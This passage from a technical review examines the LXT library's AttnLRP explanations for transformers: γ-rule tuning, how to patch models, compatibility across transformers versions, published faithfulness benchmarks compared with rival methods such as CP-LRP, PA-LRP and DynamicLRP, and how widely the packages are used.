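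Vision transformers produce noisy heatmaps under the ε-rule, so they need the γ-rule in their linear and convolutional layers. For the example neuron, a γ of 1 changes the scores from 6 and −1 to about 5.45 and −0.45, and a γ of 100 almost eliminates the negative score. A higher γ removes noise but also evidence against the prediction.

LXT takes its γ-rule from Zennit and patches it to work with the efficient variant. The tutorial tries three values of γ for convolutional layers and five for linear layers, then displays all 15 heatmaps for the user to compare by eye. Choosing γ this way is risky because the tidiest heatmap may not be the most faithful. Achtibat and colleagues list the need to tune γ as a limitation of the method.

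### Adding a model and keeping patches working

To add a model, a developer writes a patch file and registers it in LXT's list of default patches. The patch has to make the following changes:

1. Apply the identity rule to activation functions.
2. Halve the gradients at products in gated layers, if the model has them.
3. Halve the gradients at both matrix multiplications in attention.
4. Stop the gradient through the divisor in normalization layers.

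Some models use a faster attention function that performs all the steps in one call, so the patch can't intervene between them. For these models, the patch halves the gradients of the queries and keys before the call and the gradient of the output after it, which has the same effect.

Arras and colleagues describe a way to check LRP code. With all of a model's biases set to zero, the token scores should add up to the logit. The check suits CP-LRP better than AttnLRP, because AttnLRP's softmax rule does not preserve all of the relevance.

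Developers can either edit a copy of the model's code or patch Hugging Face's code as it runs. Editing is easier, but LXT's developers consider patching more future-proof, though they warn that Hugging Face's regular updates will break dependencies. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution* explains that each model's code sits in a self-contained file. LXT's patches replace particular functions and classes in that file, so a patch may no longer work if an update renames or restructures them. The user might not notice, because PyTorch could still return an ordinary gradient for an operation the patch missed, and LXT would still produce a heatmap.

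LXT's package page lists transformers 4.52.4 as the tested version. The library's next major version, 5.0.0, was its first major release in five years and brought refactored internals and backwards-incompatible changes (*pypi transformers 5.0.0*). By 6 November 2026, the library had reached version 5.22.2 (Releasebot, *Hugging Face Release Notes*, 2026).

Updates to the transformers library can break other software that relies on it. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Hugging Face issued a fix on 29 October 2026 because a recent change had stopped vLLM, a program for running language models, from loading some models' code.

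LXT 2.1 may still work with version 5, at least in part. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, a toolkit for investigating language models' mistakes, contains a modified copy of LXT and requires transformers 4.57.3 or later. Its developers extended the patches for Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, which suggests that LXT's approach can be adapted to newer versions of transformers, but doesn't show that the original package runs on them unchanged.

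Version 4.52.4 is the safest choice for the models in LXT's table. It doesn't include newer ones such as Mistral Large 4, which Hugging Face added in version 5.22.0. To explain that model, a user would need the newer library and a new patch.

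## How accurate are LXT's explanations, and who uses the two tools?

AttnLRP, the method LXT implements, scored at or near the top in most published comparisons on language models, with GPT-2 as the clearest exception. But researchers measure accuracy in several ways that sometimes give conflicting results, and many of the favourable results come from Achtibat's own institute. Outside the institute, Microsoft and researchers at the University of Waterloo have worked with LXT.

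### The 2024 tests

Nobody knows the true relevance of a token, so researchers test explanations indirectly. In the AttnLRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens step by step, replacing their embeddings with zeros, and tracked the logit of the model's prediction. If the relevance scores are right, removing the most relevant tokens first should lower the logit quickly, while removing the least relevant first should leave it high for a long time. The faithfulness score is the gap between the average logits in the two runs.

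When Llama 2-7b predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, for example, the logit averaged 9.08 when the tokens with the lowest AttnLRP relevance scores were removed first and −1.85 when those with the highest were removed first, a difference of 10.93. The paper also reports tests of the same model on IMDB film reviews and of a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Wikipedia | IMDB | ImageNet |
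|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 | 6.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Gradient-weighted attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers after weighting them by gradients. It comes fairly close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia but not on the other two datasets.

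On ImageNet, the γ-rule matters far more than the attention rules. With the ε-rule in every linear and convolutional layer, AttnLRP scored 2.79 and CP-LRP scored 2.53. The γ-rule raised both scores above 6. Achtibat and colleagues chose their γ values by searching for the best score on this kind of test, rather than by eye, as in LXT's tutorial.

A known weakness of removal tests is that the logit may fall because a text full of gaps is unlike anything in the model's training data, rather than because an important word is missing. Comparing the two removal orders reduces this problem, since both produce texts with gaps.

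Achtibat and colleagues also used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about text passages. They kept the questions that the models answered correctly and checked whether the token scored as most relevant was part of the answer in the passage. They also measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens that were both in the answer and positively scored by the number that met at least one of those conditions.

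| Method | Mixtral 8x7b: top token correct | Mixtral 8x7b: overlap | Flan-T5-XL: top token correct | Flan-T5-XL: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

AtMan weakens the attention paid to one token at a time and measures how the output changes. On Mixtral, it marked the whole answer better than AttnLRP, but AttnLRP was better at finding a single correct token.

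These figures measure whether an explanation looks plausible, which is not quite the same as whether it is faithful, because a model may use words outside the answer. In one example, Flan-T5 had to find how many tons of dust blow out of the Sahara each year. AttnLRP ranked the correct number highest but also gave positive or negative relevance to other numbers in the passage. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the model was distinguishing the right quantity from similar ones. If so, the explanation was accurate, but any positive relevance outside the answer would still lower its overlap score.

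### Where the lead over CP-LRP comes from

To find out which rules help, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and switched to AttnLRP's rules in one type of layer after another.

| Rules | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token correct |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP in gated layers too | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| AttnLRP in routing layers too | – | 0.96 |

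Routing layers decide which of Mixtral's sub-networks, called experts, process each token. Llama 2 has none.

On Wikipedia, the attention rules account for about half of the improvement and the gated layers for the rest. On Mixtral, they account for 20 of the 46 percentage points. But the original CP-LRP paper did not discuss gated or routing layers, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend the method by treating the gates as constants. A different extension might have narrowed the gap. AttnLRP's lead is small on Flan-T5, which has neither type of layer.

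The comparison also changes AttnLRP's softmax and product rules in attention at the same time, so it shows that the two rules together help on these tests, but not whether each helps on its own.

### Cost

For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a method that removes one token at a time needs 4,096 forward passes. LRP with gradient checkpointing needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt.

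More computation does not guarantee a better explanation. KernelSHAP, which estimates each input's contribution from many altered copies, used 2,000 samples per explanation on ViT-B-16 but scored 4.71, below AttnLRP's 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues did not run KernelSHAP on the large language models because it would have required too much computation.

LRP's disadvantage is its memory use. On a machine with four 40 GB graphics cards, removal-based methods could explain Llama 2-70b with a full 4,096-token prompt, but LRP ran out of memory.

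### Scores for neurons

The paper's evidence for neuron scores is much weaker than for token scores. Besides the example of the ice bears and the candy store, the researchers found a neuron in Phi-1.5 that responds to dryness, thirst and sand. Amplifying it changed the model's answer to "desert".

These are individual examples. The paper gives no success rate over many prompts and does not compare the chosen neurons with random ones or with the most active ones. Strongly amplifying neurons that AttnLRP ranks low might also change the output.

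### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested token scores on subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a model should choose "are" over "is" because of "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". They collected about 29,000 examples from real text and used the token scores to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They counted only examples where the model chose the correct form.

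The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.688 | – | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.641 | 0.560 | – | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
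| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.885 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit also splits up the logit, but it does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. It was the best method for GPT-2 but clearly worse than AttnLRP for Llama 3. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between models built from similar components. A method's good result on one model family is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

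Even on Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP assigned only 38.7% of the positive relevance to the subject on average. The highest-scoring tokens in a heatmap are therefore more informative than tokens that merely have a positive score.

The researchers computed the AttnLRP scores with LRPx and used LXT only for the speed comparison. The results are still relevant to LXT because both tools implement the same rules. However, the evidence is not fully independent, since all the researchers work at Achtibat's institute and two of them, Lapuschkin and Samek, also co-wrote the AttnLRP paper.

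### Removing one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out* compares AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit changes when a single token is missing. The study used BERT models that classify the sentiment of short texts (SST) and IMDB reviews. It measured how closely each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores, and included a removal test similar to the one in the AttnLRP paper.

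| Test | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| SST: removal score | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| IMDB: removal score | 6.36 | 6.75 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST than AttnLRP does. You et al. blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, for two reasons. Softmax gives every token some weight even when no score stands out, and the rule can count this default weight as evidence. The rule also relies on how softmax responds to small changes, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed.

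But leave-one-out is a questionable standard, since it scored lower than both LRP variants on both datasets in the removal test. One likely reason is that reviews contain redundant words. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word alone may barely change the prediction, so both get low leave-one-out scores. A removal test eventually deletes both, so a method that ranked them highly scores better. A user who wants to know the effect of deleting one word can delete it and run the model again.

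The paper locates most of the softmax error in BERT's middle and later layers. The SST results fit this, because using CP-LRP's treatment in only the last six of the 12 layers gave the highest correlation, 0.55. On IMDB, however, using it in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while using it in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

AttnLRP's layer-by-layer comparison only partly addresses this. Its attention rules improved on CP-LRP, but the comparison used a different model, Llama 2, and a removal test. On BERT, AttnLRP does better on the grammar benchmark and CP-LRP does better on the SST correlation, so the better variant depends on what is being tested as well as on the model.

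To measure how much the order of multiplication matters, You and colleagues built two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's explanations of the two had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas Integrated Gradients gave identical explanations. Unlike these networks, standard transformers apply softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered this way. The experiment therefore does not show how large the problem is for the models LXT supports.

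The paper does not say that its AttnLRP scores came from LXT. Its criticism of the rules still applies to LXT, but LXT's exact scores might differ.

### Missing positions

Bakish and colleagues added rules for positional encoding and compared the result, PA-LRP, with AttnLRP in tests that add or remove tokens in order of relevance. In their main text, they name AttnLRP as the baseline but not LXT.

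PA-LRP brought only a small improvement for Llama 3-8B. One score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. For Llama 2-7B on IMDB, the same score rose from 0.779 to 0.796. Relevance from positions alone scored 0.771 there, almost as high as AttnLRP, which suggests that positions carry useful information.

The gain also depends on how PA-LRP combines the scores. The method collects positional relevance separately in each layer and adds up only the positive values. When Bakish and colleagues dropped this step, the Llama 2 score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Discarding negative values also means that the final heatmap can't show evidence against the prediction.

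Results for image models were mixed. For all three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, PA-LRP was better at identifying image regions the model did not need, but it was worse in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant regions first.

### A rival without code for each model

Kevin Lee and Pablo Millan Arias of the University of Waterloo developed DynamicLRP to avoid writing new code for every architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, they report that rules for 47 basic operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. The models include Whisper, a speech recogniser, and Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, neither of which LXT supports.

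Coverage means only that a rule exists, and the explanation can still be inaccurate. Lee and Millan Arias tested accuracy on four of the models. For the vision transformer ViT-B-16, they compared DynamicLRP with an AttnLRP implementation built on Zennit, which is how they describe LXT.

| | AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Iterations per second | 6.02 | 9.74 |
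| Peak graphics memory | 0.96 GB | 1.6 GB |

The equal faithfulness scores are unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. In this test, DynamicLRP also skipped softmax, as CP-LRP does. In practice, DynamicLRP was about 1.6 times as fast but used about 1.7 times as much memory.

For question answering, the paper compares DynamicLRP's 95% on Flan-T5-large with the 94% that Achtibat and colleagues reported in 2024 for the larger Flan-T5-XL. The comparison involves different models and no new run of LXT, so the one-point difference is little evidence of which tool is better.

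The paper also compares DynamicLRP with Zennit, the library zennit-crp is built on. On the image classifier VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 for faithfulness and Zennit's LRP scored 1.69, while Zennit was faster and used less memory.

### Who uses the packages

LXT's page has a "Hall of Fame" of papers that used the package, which is a good place to start looking for more examples. Researchers who cite AttnLRP may not have run LXT. Bakish and colleagues, for example, built on the AttnLRP rules and published their own code.

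At Achtibat's institute, Arras and colleagues ran LXT, and the creators of CRP have continued to extend the method.

Outside the institute, the Waterloo comparison used AttnLRP as the standard for a competing tool to match. Microsoft built a copy of LXT into Debug-XAI and had to extend the patches to do so. Both cases suggest that LXT is useful to other researchers, but that its model-by-model design creates extra work for them.

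Julia-XAI demonstrates its Julia version of CRP on LeNet-5. Ecosyste.ms' *RelevancePropagation.jl*, an undated snapshot of that package's repository, lists seven releases, seven stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) and two forks (copies of the code). The package reimplements CRP, so its users do not count as users of zennit-crp.

zennit-crp itself had 123 stars and 18 forks at the end of January 2025, according to RepositoryStats, which ranked it 66th of 176 repositories tagged "explainable-ai". These numbers show some interest but not how many people run the package. Someone can star a repository without installing it, or install the package without visiting GitHub.
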